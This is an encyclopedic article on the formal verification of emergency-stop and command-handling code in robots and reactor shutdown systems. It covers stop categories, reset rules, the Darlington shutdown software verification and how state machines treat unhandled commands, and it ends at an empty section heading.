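# Formal verification of shutdown and command code in autonomous machines

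## What it means to stop a machine, and to prove that it stops

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a precise description of what it should do. A proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a test covers only some. Autonomous machines are an obvious place to apply it because they sense and act for long stretches without a person steering. It is needed above all in the code that stops them when a person presses a button, a command arrives by radio, or the machine's own sensors detect danger. Such code is usually short and rarely runs, and if it fails there may be no chance to try again.

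The need for a dependable stop was clear early in the history of factory robots. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over the safety fence around a robot and accidentally set its arm moving. Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that opening the fence would have cut the power, but Urada's colleagues did not know this and could not help him until someone managed to power the robot down.

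### From the button to the brake

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts a hazard or reduces an existing one. The function must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it overrides everything else the machine is doing. One clause, which bears directly on the 1981 accident, states that a person deciding whether to press the button should not have to consider what pressing it will do.

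When an operator presses the red stop button for a robot arm in a fenced cell, the button latches and forces open two sets of contacts, each in its own circuit. Both circuits normally carry current. A safety controller, separate from the computer that plans the arm's motion, monitors them and stops the arm if either loses current. ABB, a large robot manufacturer, uses such double channels for all the hardware stops on its IRC5 controller. Because the signal to stop is a loss of current, a break in either circuit has the same effect as pressing the button. According to *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, a manual from the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, one cut wire is enough to stop the arm.

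In some robots, the safety controller then releases a pair of contactors, heavy switches that an electromagnet holds closed. Springs open them, disconnecting the motors from the power supply. In other robots, the supply stays connected, but the drive, the electronics that feed the motor, stops producing the pulses that turn it. Engineers call this safe torque off. Either way, the motor no longer produces torque, so the brake has to hold the arm. A spring closes the brake unless a current holds it open.

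So every link needs energy to keep the machine moving and none to stop it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the same idea to radio control by requiring remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. According to an ABB manual, an emergency stop cuts power generally but leaves the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand live, and rescuers may need those if the arm has pinned someone.

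Relays and wires once did all of this. Software now does much of the middle part. PLCopen, an industrial-automation association, includes a standard emergency-stop block in its *Concepts and Function Blocks for Safety Functions* (2023).

### Stop categories and the safe state

Cutting the power immediately is one of several ways to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' arms use all three.

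- Category 0 removes the power immediately. The arm does this when its safety system detects certain faults, such as the cut wire. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns.
- Category 1 brakes under control and then removes the power. On these arms the red button has this effect: the arm slows down along its path, and the power goes off once it stands still.
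- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on. When a person breaks the beam of a light curtain, Universal Robots explains, the arm halts and the controller monitors the standstill. Work can resume automatically afterwards, if the installer has set it up that way.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 keeps the path predictable, but it relies on the drive working properly for roughly the last half second, which is a drawback in an emergency. Category 0 depends less on the electronics but gives up control of the path. ABB ships the robot in question with category 0 as the default, though it says it prefers category 1.

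Both standards have been stable for years. ISO 13850 dates from 2015, and ISO put it under periodic review in October 2025. The current text of the other, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), combines the sixth edition of 2016 with an amendment. A seventh edition was still in draft in February 2026.

Each of these stops is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. An arm with good brakes is in a safe state when it stands still without power. But a magnetic chuck, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, may drop or throw the piece if it loses power, and ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep operating through the stop. Stopping can itself be dangerous for some machines, such as a car in fast traffic or a legged robot in mid-stride.

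### Why releasing the button must not restart the machine

An emergency stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, usually by twisting or pulling the button out of its latch. Under ISO 13850 this reset must not start the machine. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, too, releasing the device may only permit a restart. On the ABB robot the operator therefore releases the button and then presses another one marked Motors On.

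A large cell has several emergency stop buttons, and the person who releases one may not be able to see the colleague who pressed it, or someone who went in to clear a jam after the arm stopped. Requiring a separate start command leaves time to look. Even so, ISO warns against counting the emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up, so a worker who enters the cell needs a safeguard other than a pressed button.

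### A machine with two states

The reset rule makes a good first exercise in verification, because an obvious program gets it wrong.

Suppose a controller has two states, stopped and running, and begins in the stopped state. Many times a second it reads two inputs: `estop`, which is true while the emergency-stop button is in, and `start`, which is true while the start button is down. It then computes its next state in one line:

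`running_next = (running or start) and not estop`

A running machine keeps running, a stopped one runs if someone presses start, and the emergency stop beats both.

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. One safety property for this machine is that if `estop` is true, the next state is stopped. There are four cases to check, since the machine may be running or stopped and the start button may be up or down. The line gives "stopped" in all four, so the property holds. Model checking is this procedure done by a computer. The tool starts at the initial state, applies every possible input, and records each new state it reaches. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more, checking the property at every step.

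The reset rule must keep the machine stopped beyond the reading where `estop` changes from true to false. Otherwise, if somebody has taped the start button down, the machine could restart at the next reading.

1. `estop` is true and `start` is true. The next state is stopped.
2. `estop` is false and `start` is true. The next state is running.

Releasing the emergency stop has started the machine, which violates the property. A sequence of steps that leads to a violation is called a counterexample. It is often a model checker's most useful output, because the programmer can replay it step by step.

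A hasty programmer might fix this by making the controller ignore `start` only in the reading where the emergency-stop button comes out. The property then holds in every case, and the tool reports success. But one reading later, perhaps a hundredth of a second, `start` is still true and no longer blocked, so the machine runs. The proof is correct, but the property is weaker than the rule it was meant to express.

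A better version allows the machine to go from stopped to running only in a reading where the start button has just gone down. The controller now has to remember where that button was:

`running_next = (running or (start and not start_before)) and not estop`

`start_before` must be true at power-on, or a taped-down start button would start the machine immediately. Remembering this value doubles the number of states to four. With four combinations of inputs, there are sixteen cases, few enough to check by hand. The machine goes from stopped to running in exactly one of them, when `start_before` is false, `start` is true and `estop` is false.

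Checking every state by hand quickly becomes impractical. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so thirty variables allow about a billion, and a speed or position that varies continuously allows infinitely many. Theorem proving avoids the enumeration by reasoning about the formula. If `estop` is true, then `not estop` is false, and an "and" with a false part is false, so the next state is stopped. This argument would still hold if the bracket contained a thousand more variables.

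The usual way to prove a claim about a whole run is induction, which splits the proof into smaller statements called proof obligations. Suppose the claim is that the machine is never running just after a reading that shows the emergency-stop button pressed. The obligations are that the claim holds at power-on and that any single step preserves it. A computer checks each proof, and the verification is complete only when every obligation has been proved. If attempts to prove an obligation fail, there may be a bug, or the claim may just be too weak to support the induction.

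A machine that never runs would pass every check so far. Excluding it requires a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. For example, if the emergency-stop button stays out, a fresh press of start eventually sets the machine running. No finite record can refute this property, since the good event might still come, so a counterexample is a loop that the machine can repeat forever without that event occurring. For stopping, "eventually" is of little use, because an arm that halts after an hour would comply. Adding a deadline rules out late stops and turns the requirement into a safety property, which a single late stop refutes.

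### From the program to the world

The formula covers only two inputs and one output. People want the arm to stop before it touches someone, but the formula includes neither the arm nor the person. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how requirements about the physical world connect to statements about a machine's inputs and outputs.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a condition on the world outside the computer, and a specification as a condition on the boundary where the computer and the world share events and states. A specification may mention only those shared events and states, constrain only what the computer controls, and depend only on what has already happened. In the paper's example, entries through a zoo turnstile must never exceed payments. The computer cannot detect an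 entry or make anybody pay, but it can lock the barrier, and visitors cannot push through a locked barrier. The specification relies on that last fact, a property of the turnstile rather than the software, to meet the requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation as

E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S alone.

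Jackson's lift example shows how meeting a requirement depends on E. The requirement is that a rising car stops at the floor. The software cannot read the car's position directly. It has access only to the motor switch and to a sensor that is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. The specification is to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off, so it stops 0.25 inch below the floor. If the brake wears until the car coasts for 12 inches, the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the software behaves exactly as before.

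### Five places where a gap can open

The first inference depends on a second. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) also includes the program and the platform that runs it, which together must guarantee the specification, just as the specification and the world must guarantee the requirement. Behaviour can depart from what people intended at each of these five points: the world, the requirement, the specification, the program and the platform.

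1. A wrong requirement. The engineers ask for an arm that halts on command and forget to ask that the gripper keep its hold, so the stop drops a heavy part on somebody's foot. A proof cannot reveal this, because it takes the requirement as given.

2. A false assumption about the world. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, sets out the logic in the crew manual. Automatic braking begins when the ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift, extend; after a landing they extend only once the main landing gear has touched down. The sensors did not detect that the aircraft was on the runway, and braking came late. Ladkin's advice is to give every such condition two names, one for the fact and one for the sensed value, so that nobody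 mistakes the second for the first.

3. A specification with gaps. Jackson and Zave admit that they do not know how the turnstile reacts to two lock signals in a row. It might ignore the second, or jam. They give the situation a state of its own and assert nothing about it, which at least keeps the ignorance visible. A software specification has a gap of this kind when a command can arrive in a state for which nobody defined a response. The two-state controller has none, since its formula yields a next state for every combination, but few real controllers fit on one line. The weak version of the reset rule is a gap too: it left out the reading after the release.

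4. Code that does not meet the specification. The first program above, with the taped start button, is a case. Jackson places the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, in this class of straightforward programming errors. Model checking and theorem proving apply most directly here, and when someone calls a program "verified" without further detail, this is normally the only gap they have closed.

5. A platform that does not run the code as written. A compiler can mistranslate a correct program, a processor can have a design fault, and another task can occupy the processor while the stop routine waits. Programmers may treat the computer as a formal system, Jackson argues, because its builders took care to make it behave like its manual. A proof about source code depends on that care, and it holds for the running machine only as far as the compiler, the processor and the scheduling of tasks match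 the description that the proof assumed.

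## Software takes over the shutdown of a nuclear reactor, 1985 to 2002

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its predecessors had hardware interlocks, circuits that blocked the beam if the settings were wrong, but AECL left that protection to software on the Therac-25. Some faults forced the operator to reset the machine. After many others it only paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, for "proceed", once. Minor faults were so frequent that operators pressed it out of habit.

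In the same years, AECL was writing software to shut down nuclear reactors. Asmis headed the division of Canada's nuclear regulator that had to accept or reject this software. His *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* puts the Therac-25 first among the cases a software regulator will have heard of.

### The Darlington shutdown systems

The reactors were at Darlington, a four-reactor station that the public utility Ontario Hydro was building east of Toronto. Each reactor has two shutdown systems with separate sensors, cables and computers. The rod system drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The poison system injects gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel. Other computers run the reactor from day to day. The shutdown computers only have to compare readings with limits and "trip" (shut down) the reactor when a reading goes out of range.

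Both systems have three channels, each with its own trip computer, and act when two of the three call for a trip. Relays count the votes in the rod system, and software counts them in the poison system. The rod system's program runs without an operating system and repeats its calculation about every 50 milliseconds. Each system may be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year.

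Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston's 1993 survey of formal methods in industry gives the fullest account of what followed. They and a colleague interviewed the utility, Ontario Hydro, as well as AECL, the regulator's reviewer and the outside consultants. The shutdown systems were the first reactor safety systems in Canada to run on software. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save about C$1 million and to make late design changes easier.

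### A finished program that nobody could review

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised no objection in principle in 1982. In 1985 it made the procedural complaint that the developers were departing from their own plan and had begun coding before the specification was finished. The question of how anyone could know the program was right became central only in 1986 and 1987, after years of coding and testing. By then the board's staff were convinced there was a serious problem but could not say exactly what it was.

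Asmis explains why more testing would not have settled the matter. Engineers test a reactor's containment building by pressurising it to 1.15 times its design load, and if it holds, they can trust it at every lower pressure. Software lacks this continuity, so correct results for two neighbouring inputs do not guarantee a correct result for an input between them. The usual remedies of reliability engineering also do not carry over well, because a duplicate of the program repeats its errors and programmers who work independently tend to make related mistakes. The board therefore decided to base inspection on mathematics.

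In 1987 the board hired David Parnas, a software researcher then at Queen's University in Ontario. Parnas found the documents too imprecise for anyone to review the code against them, and he advised Ontario Hydro and AECL to restructure the program. They refused, arguing that the code had a good test record and that rewriting it might introduce new errors. In January 1989, with the two sides deadlocked, Parnas proposed checking the existing code mathematically. If the check showed that the code met its specification and did nothing more, the board would stop treating the software as an obstacle to the licence.

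### Two sets of tables

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure the teams carried out for each shutdown system.

1. Engineers wrote a specification in the form of tables that gave the required behaviour for every input. They used the existing documents and experts' knowledge of the reactor, and did not consult the code.
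2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, showing what it actually computed.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
4. The utility and AECL presented the results to the board in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant as moderator.

*Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification* (Lawford, Froebel and Moum, 2001) illustrates such a table with a simplified pressure trip that has a limit of 2,450. In a deadband of 50 units below the limit, the trip keeps its previous state so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly when the pressure hovers near the limit.

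| Pressure p | Trip |
|---|---|
| p ≤ 2,400 | off |
| 2,400 < p < 2,450 | as before |
| p ≥ 2,450 | on |

A table like this must pass two checks, and this one passes both. Coverage, which the papers also call completeness, means that every possible pressure satisfies at least one condition, and disjointness means that no pressure satisfies more than one. If the last row read p > 2,450, a pressure of exactly 2,450 would match no row, and the programmer would have to guess what to do. In a table of commands, the same gap would be an unhandled command. If the first row read p ≤ 2,450, that pressure would match two rows with opposite results. Neither check can show whether 2,450 is the right limit for the reactor.

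Now suppose that a programmer had implemented the trip like this:

`margin = 2450 - p`

`if margin <= 0: trip = on`

`if margin > 50: trip = off`

An analyst who derives a table from the code has to eliminate `margin`, because the table may contain only the program's inputs, its outputs and their previous values. Substituting 2450 − p for `margin` gives "on" for p ≥ 2,450, "off" for p < 2,400, and "as before" in between. This table differs from the specification's only at exactly 2,400, where the specification requires the trip to be off but the code leaves it as it was. The discrepancy is harmless because the code errs on the side of shutting down. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division judged such cases, and the programmers changed the code only where safety was in question.

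The teams did all this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to type up the tables. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a member of the verification effort, shows one routine of 433 lines. Only 34 of those lines are executable, but the routine's tables would take up about 21 pages.

### From the pipe to the rods

A table about a program's inputs and outputs leaves out the plant. Parnas and the computer scientist Jan Madey made the connection with what they called the four-variable model, which distinguishes four sets of quantities:

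- monitored quantities (M), which exist in the plant, such as the pressure in a pipe;
- inputs (I), the numbers that the computer reads;
- outputs (O), the values that the computer writes;
- controlled quantities (C), again in the plant, such as the position of the rods.

Four functions connect them. IN describes how the sensors turn M into I, SOF how the software turns I into O, and OUT how the output hardware turns O into C. REQ is the requirement, the effect on C that each state of the plant should have. The system is correct if

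REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The small circle means that the functions apply in order from right to left. Under all plant conditions, the sensors, program and output hardware together must produce the result that the requirement specifies. In Jackson's terms, IN and OUT are assumptions about the world, which can become false if, for example, a sensor drifts. The model also gives a fact and its sensed value separate names, as Ladkin advises.

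Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, follow a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin along this path. The sensor turns the temperature into 3.4 volts, a converter turns the voltage into the number 2785, and a software module turns the number back into 500 kelvin, 0.3 kelvin below the actual temperature.

Such a loss can make a requirement impossible to meet. Suppose the pressure converter drops everything after the decimal point, and the pressure falls to 2,400.5 while the trip is on. That is still inside the deadband, so the trip should stay on. But the software receives 2,400, the same input it would receive at a true pressure of 2,400, when the trip should go off. No program can give different answers to identical inputs. Lawford and colleagues resolved this by noting that the sensors are accurate only to within 5 units, so the sharp boundary in the requirement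 was stricter than necessary. The verifiers had to argue this by hand because their tools could not handle tolerances.

The 1989 specification covered only part of the equation. It described the software's inputs and outputs, though Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that he would have preferred it to describe physical quantities. The inspection could therefore show that the code met its specification, but the reactor experts had to judge whether the specification met the requirement.

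### A licence with conditions

Inspection of the rod system began in August 1989, and inspection of the poison system ended in February 1990. The board then allowed Darlington to run at full power. In its letter of 23 February, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to propose a standard for such software and then redesign the software. Until then, the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the board feared it could not judge even a modest change without repeating the whole verification.

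The work had taken about 35 person-years. One contractor, hired for six weeks, stayed for nearly ten months. Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the shutdown computers at about C$16 million, including hardware and about C$4 million for verification. Ontario Hydro had chosen the design partly to save C$1 million. The software delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and each month cost C$20 million in interest, although vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station.

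Kelly gives much higher figures: $18 million for the verification and, later in the same talk, more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". The $18 million is 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, presumably sixty people working sixty-hour weeks for a year at $100 an hour. Craigen and colleagues report that the team never exceeded 25 to 30 people, so their lower figure is easier to believe.

The participants disagree about what the inspection found, so it is harder to tell whether the money made the reactor safer. The AECL engineer in charge of the specification recalled no major discrepancies, and Ontario Hydro maintained that no safety-related problem had been found. Parnas said the inspection had caught a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. In a later talk, *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas (2005) reported that 218 discrepancies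 had been found after six years of careful testing, and only one error in the fifteen years of use since. He did not name the plant at that point, but the dates fit Darlington.

Not all of the 218 were dangerous, as the harmless difference at 2,400 shows. Craigen and colleagues, who had heard all sides and had no stake in the outcome, concluded that safety was an issue in a few instances and that the programmers changed the code there. Their conclusion seems the best supported, and it contradicts Kelly's "no increase in safety". Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher whom Ontario Hydro had hired, recommended a cheaper technique called fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from a dangerous outcome to the code that could cause it. It turned up no error that could endanger the reactor, but it led to 42 changes.

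### The redesign

Parnas had warned that, without restructuring, the mathematics would take longer and cost more than necessary. Wassyng and colleagues came to the same view from the utility's side. They argued that checking a program after its completion is much harder than it has to be, and that the step from code back to specification is too big to take at once. People often cite the 35 person-years as an argument against tables. Lawford and Wassyng reply that no other formal method would have done better on code whose programmers had never planned for a proof. They worked on the redesign and so had reason to defend it, but the board's reviewer also remarked that the programmers had not written the code with formal methods in mind.

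Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote their own standard for the redesign, which ran through the 1990s. This time the tables came before the code. One set gave the requirements and another the design, and programmers wrote most of the code directly from the design tables. The verifiers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of making the single larger comparison of 1989. The designers also put each feature that was likely to change in its own module and gave constants a permitted range, so that a new value within the range would not require a new proof.

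Reactor engineers had found the 1989 tables close to unreadable, and the tables had to change before anyone would use them. Wassyng and Lawford recall in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* that turning the tables sideways, so that they read from left to right like ordinary text, "worked wonders". The cells could now contain phrases that the engineers already used, each defined exactly in its own table. One such table covers the ON and OFF buttons that an operator uses to request or cancel a special trip limit, with a row for every combination. Pressing both buttons at once counts as a request. In the more detailed version, a button that stays down long enough to be considered stuck also counts as a request.

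The new rod system had 84 monitored quantities, 27 controlled quantities and about 280 subprograms, too many for anyone to prove the four-variable equation all at once. The verifiers took one output at a time and divided its calculation into blocks. In each block, they compared a small part of the requirements with the matching part of the design. The two systems together had more than 200 blocks.

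### What the prover found

The project used PVS, the Prototype Verification System, for these comparisons. PVS is a theorem prover from the research institute SRI International. A purpose-built tool extracted the tables from the word-processor files and turned each block into a theorem. PVS also generates proof obligations for coverage and disjointness from every table, and it can often prove them automatically. When a proof fails, the remaining formulas often point to a counterexample.

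Lawford and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, simplified from the real project. Some trips matter only near full power, so the software switches them in when power rises to a level Kin and out when it falls to Kout. The requirements had a separate table for each such trip. A developer noticed that they were nearly identical and designed one general routine, with Kin and Kout as parameters:

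| Power | Trip logic |
|---|---|
| power ≤ Kout | out |
| Kout < power < Kin | as before |
| power ≥ Kin | in |

PVS could not prove that the rows were disjoint. If Kin and Kout are both 70, a power of 70 satisfies both the first row and the last, so the trip logic is both out and in. The developer had assumed that Kin would always be larger but had not written that down. Once the table included the condition, PVS proved both checks automatically. It also generated a new obligation to prove that Kin exceeds Kout wherever the design used the routine.

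Before anyone had written the code, the verifiers found another error by comparison, one that tests could easily have missed. Every five seconds the trip computer sends a flag that should be true if the pressure trip has been on at any time since the last transmission. The design cleared the flag at each transmission and set it again only at a pressure of 2,450 or more. If the pressure reaches 2,460 and then settles at 2,430, the trip stays on because 2,430 is in the deadband, but the flag becomes false after the next transmission and stays false.

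PVS and the tool proved roughly 70% of the blocks, according to Lawford and Wassyng. Careful manual arguments covered the rest, mainly blocks that depended on timing or on the order in which the main program called its parts. For each system, one person needed less than two weeks to run the block proofs and document the discrepancies. The verifiers were engineers who had never used a prover and had taken a week's course. Those two weeks exclude building the tools, checking the code and writing some 1,500 pages of requirements, design and verification documents per system, so they shouldn't be compared with the 35 person-years of 1989. The clearer gain was that when a document changed, the team could rerun every proof overnight and see which ones failed.

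Wassyng and Lawford still called timing an unsolved problem after working on the project from 1989 to 2002. Their best example of people misreading a precise text also concerned timing. The requirements specified a time tolerance for each pair of monitored and controlled quantities, but not for certain intermediate calculations. One group concluded that any delay was acceptable in those calculations, while another concluded that no delay was. Both groups cited the mathematics, and the resulting design was very different from what the verifiers expected.

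### Who checks the prover

At Darlington, people also proved by hand everything that the tools proved, because nobody had verified the prover, PVS, and an error in it could let a false theorem through. A safety regulator will normally accept a tool as the only check on a critical step if the tool is qualified, meaning there is evidence that it can be trusted to the same degree as the system it checks.

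*Software tools for safety-critical software development* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2005) explains that a tool usually qualifies for use in the Canadian nuclear industry either because it was developed as rigorously as the shutdown software itself or because it has a long record of reliable use. A tool that a utility builds for one project rarely qualifies either way, since rigorous development costs too much and the tool has too few users to establish a record. The project therefore used its tools but also repeated the work manually. This lost most of the savings but kept the gain in quality, because a prover can catch errors that a tired reader misses by seeing what they expect to see.

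A second prover could replace the human. Wassyng and colleagues hold that a proof from an unverified prover needs further evidence, such as a proof of the same theorem from a different prover. Lawford and Wassyng expect most projects to need two tools for this reason, because showing that one tool is sound will probably be difficult or impossible. Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if both can make the same mistake, and both depend on someone having stated the theorem correctly. The Darlington team already used two tools in a limited way. Its own table tools checked the documents for coverage and disjointness, and PVS then repeated the checks.

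The compiler was open to the same doubt, since the inspectors had checked only source code. Asmis says that the board judged the compilers reliable from their record in service and relied on testing to check them. Kelly lists the compiler, timing and the poison system's kernel (the small program that ran its clock and handled fatal errors) among the "real issues" that the formal process ignored. He goes too far on timing, since the 1989 teams analysed concurrent processes separately and the later ones argued about timing by hand. He has a point about the compiler, because only testing covered the step from source code to the running machine. Lawford and Wassyng advise against promoting formal verification as a way to test less, because a proof is about a model of the system and does not run the system itself, as a test does.

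## Commands that no state handles, 1987 to 2026

The trip tables at Darlington had to cover every possible pressure. A robot that takes commands likewise needs an entry for every command in every state, because the person sending a command may not know what the robot is doing.

In this example, a delivery robot has a platform that raises parcels to a customer's locker. The robot has four states and accepts four commands by radio. Each cell of the table gives the robot's next state.

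| State | drive | lift | stop | reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | driving | lifting | stopped | waiting |
| driving | driving | driving | stopped | driving |
| lifting | lifting | lifting | | lifting |
| stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped | waiting |

A lift takes eight seconds, after which the robot returns to waiting by itself. Many entries only repeat the current state, but each records a decision. For example, the designer considered a drive command during a lift and chose to refuse it. Nobody decided what a stop command should do during a lift, so that cell is blank. The designer may have thought of stop as a command to the wheels, which are already still while the robot lifts.

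A robot is two seconds into a lift when a customer's sleeve catches on the platform, and an operator watching by camera sends a stop command. The robot has no handler for it, meaning no code to process that command in its current state. Its response depends on a convention of the language or tool the programmers used, which they may never have looked up.

### Discard the command or keep it

In 1987 the mathematician David Harel published statecharts, diagrams of state machines in which states can contain other states. The Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design, later adopted much of the idea. Statecharts react to events such as commands, sensor signals and timers, and normally discard an event that no state handles.

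In its text format for statecharts, W3C (2015), the consortium that sets web standards, defines how a program searches for a handler for an event. The program looks in the innermost active state, then in each surrounding state in turn, and discards the event if it finds no match. OMG's *UML 2.2 RTF*, a ruling from the group that maintains UML, confirms this rule for any event that the designer has not marked for keeping. Altair's *Event processing*, from the manual of a current embedded-software tool, repeats it. The program does not return to the event later. Harel and Kugler's *The Rhapsody Semantics of Statecharts* describes Rhapsody, a tool that generates running code from statecharts, in which an event lasts for only one step once it reaches the statechart.

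Under this rule the platform keeps rising for six more seconds, and pressing the button again changes nothing. The operator gets no reply and the log has no entry, so only people who can see the platform know that the command failed.

Discarding a message is often harmless, as when a sensor reports twice that a door has closed and the program drops the second report. It is dangerous when the sender treats the lack of a reply as success, especially if only the discarded command would have made the machine safe.

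UML also lets a designer mark an event as deferred in a particular state. The event then has no immediate effect and waits until the machine enters a state that does not defer it, according to O'Reilly's *deferred event*, an entry in a UML reference manual. Umple, a modelling language from the University of Ottawa, has a type of state machine that keeps every unhandled event, whether or not the designer asked for this, according to *Unspecified Events* in its manual.

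If the robot defers the stop command during a lift, the platform again rises for six seconds. The robot then enters the waiting state, takes the command from its queue and moves to the stopped state. Again nobody is told of a failure, and this failure is harder to find afterwards because the log records that the robot received and obeyed the stop command.

Deferral suits a request that will still be worth carrying out later, such as the next delivery, but it is dangerous for a command whose meaning depends on when it was sent. For example, a robot that acts on a ten-minute-old drive command may set off while someone is unloading it.

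The rules for deferral can also be unclear. Suppose an outer state, busy, defers all commands, and the lifting state inside it has a handler for stop. The designer presumably wants stop to work at once. UML 2.5 allows a handler to override a deferral. However, in *Overriding deferred events*, an issue still open in OMG's records, Selic points out that the text does not make clear whether this applies to handlers inside the deferring state. Two tools could implement the same diagram differently, so that the platform stops at once with one and six seconds later with the other.

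### Raise an error or use a default

A program can instead treat a missing handler as an error. The robotics framework Beam Bots raises an error when a command is unknown or has invalid arguments, as documented in *BB.Error.Invalid.Command*.

Raising an error interrupts the program and passes control to whatever code the programmers wrote for errors of that kind. The operator learns of the failure only if that code sends a message, and the platform stops only if that code stops it. Without such code, the control program usually ends. A platform whose brake closes when the current fails may then stop. But if the motor's electronics keep the motor at the last speed they received, the platform keeps rising with no control program running to stop it.

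Treating an unhandled command as an error is the most useful convention during development, because a blank cell in the state table shows up the first time a simulation reaches it. On a working robot, the same convention can turn a trivial oversight into a serious failure. A reset command that the robot could have ignored might shut down the whole controller while the robot is crossing a road.

The remaining option is a default action for every command that has no handler. W3C's format has a wildcard, written `*`, that matches any event. Umple has the keyword `unspecified`, which its manual illustrates with a garage door. Pressing the button opens a closed door and closes an open one, but neither moving state handles the button. Under the usual rule, nothing happens when someone presses it because a child has run under the descending door. With `unspecified`, the press takes the program to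 an error state. The code for that state contains only a comment about attempting to solve the issue, and nothing in the example stops the motor.

For the delivery robot, "go to stopped" is a sensible default. The robot halts, but the operator isn't notified unless the default action also sends a report. The drawback is that a garbled or obsolete command now halts the robot too, wherever it is.

Nested states offer a neater default. If an outer state called operating has a handler for stop, the states inside it (waiting, driving and lifting) inherit that handler, and so does any state added there later. But the search for a handler starts with the innermost state. If a programmer puts a wildcard in lifting, meaning only to ignore unknown commands there, the wildcard also intercepts stop before the outer handler can act on it.

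### Searching requirements for missing cases

All four conventions apply only after somebody has overlooked a case. In the 1990s researchers built tools to find such cases in the requirements, before anyone wrote the code.

Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson, the software-safety researcher whom Ontario Hydro had consulted about Darlington, analysed the requirements for TCAS II. TCAS II warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Its requirements were written in the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which combines nested states with tables that give the condition for each transition. Heimdahl and Leveson considered requirements complete only if they specified a response to every possible input.

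Their tool automated the coverage check from Darlington. For each input, it joined the conditions with "or" and tested whether the resulting formula was a tautology, meaning true in every possible case. The experience report *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* describes this kind of analysis on a large real specification, where the formulas are long.

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) reports that the tool found errors in the TCAS II requirements that an extensive manual review had missed. Such tools can also report errors that do not exist. A tool that treats every comparison as an independent yes-or-no fact may warn about the case where x − y is more than 1,200 and x is less than 1,200 + y, which is impossible. Engineers sorting through many false alarms may overlook the real errors.

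Heitmeyer and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory worked on a checker for SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a family of tabular notations that includes the Darlington tables. They tried it on the requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft. A team of computer scientists from the laboratory and a team of engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document.

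The checker reported 19 errors in 36 of the tables. Seventeen were real, and all of those were missing cases. Nine arose because the tables omitted the behaviour for the third value of a variable called Slewing. Three more arose when a revision increased the number of steering phases from three to four and some tables were not updated.

Heitmeyer and colleagues explain convincingly why the reviewers had caught the overlaps in these tables but not the gaps. Overlapping entries are both on the page, but to notice a missing value, a reader has to know that it exists, and the document listed the possible values elsewhere or not at all. The checker took 245 seconds to analyze these tables and 700 rows of others. Parnas had complained that doing such checks by hand distracted the Darlington reviewers from harder questions about safety.

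The SCR checker would nevertheless have missed the robot's blank cell, because it checked for gaps only in condition tables, which define a value for as long as some condition holds. In SCR's event tables, an event that is not listed changes nothing. This rule shortens the tables, one of which ran to more than 14 pages for the A-7, but it also makes an oversight look the same as a deliberate omission. Since a stop command is an event, the blank would mean that the robot stays in lifting and discards the command. Heimdahl and Leveson's criterion would have exposed the blank because it required an explicit response.

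Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024) have since applied the idea to Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes how they check Simulink's requirements tables with an SMT solver, a program that handles arithmetic as well as logic and can therefore rule out impossible cases like the one with 1,200.

### P and the Windows 8 USB driver

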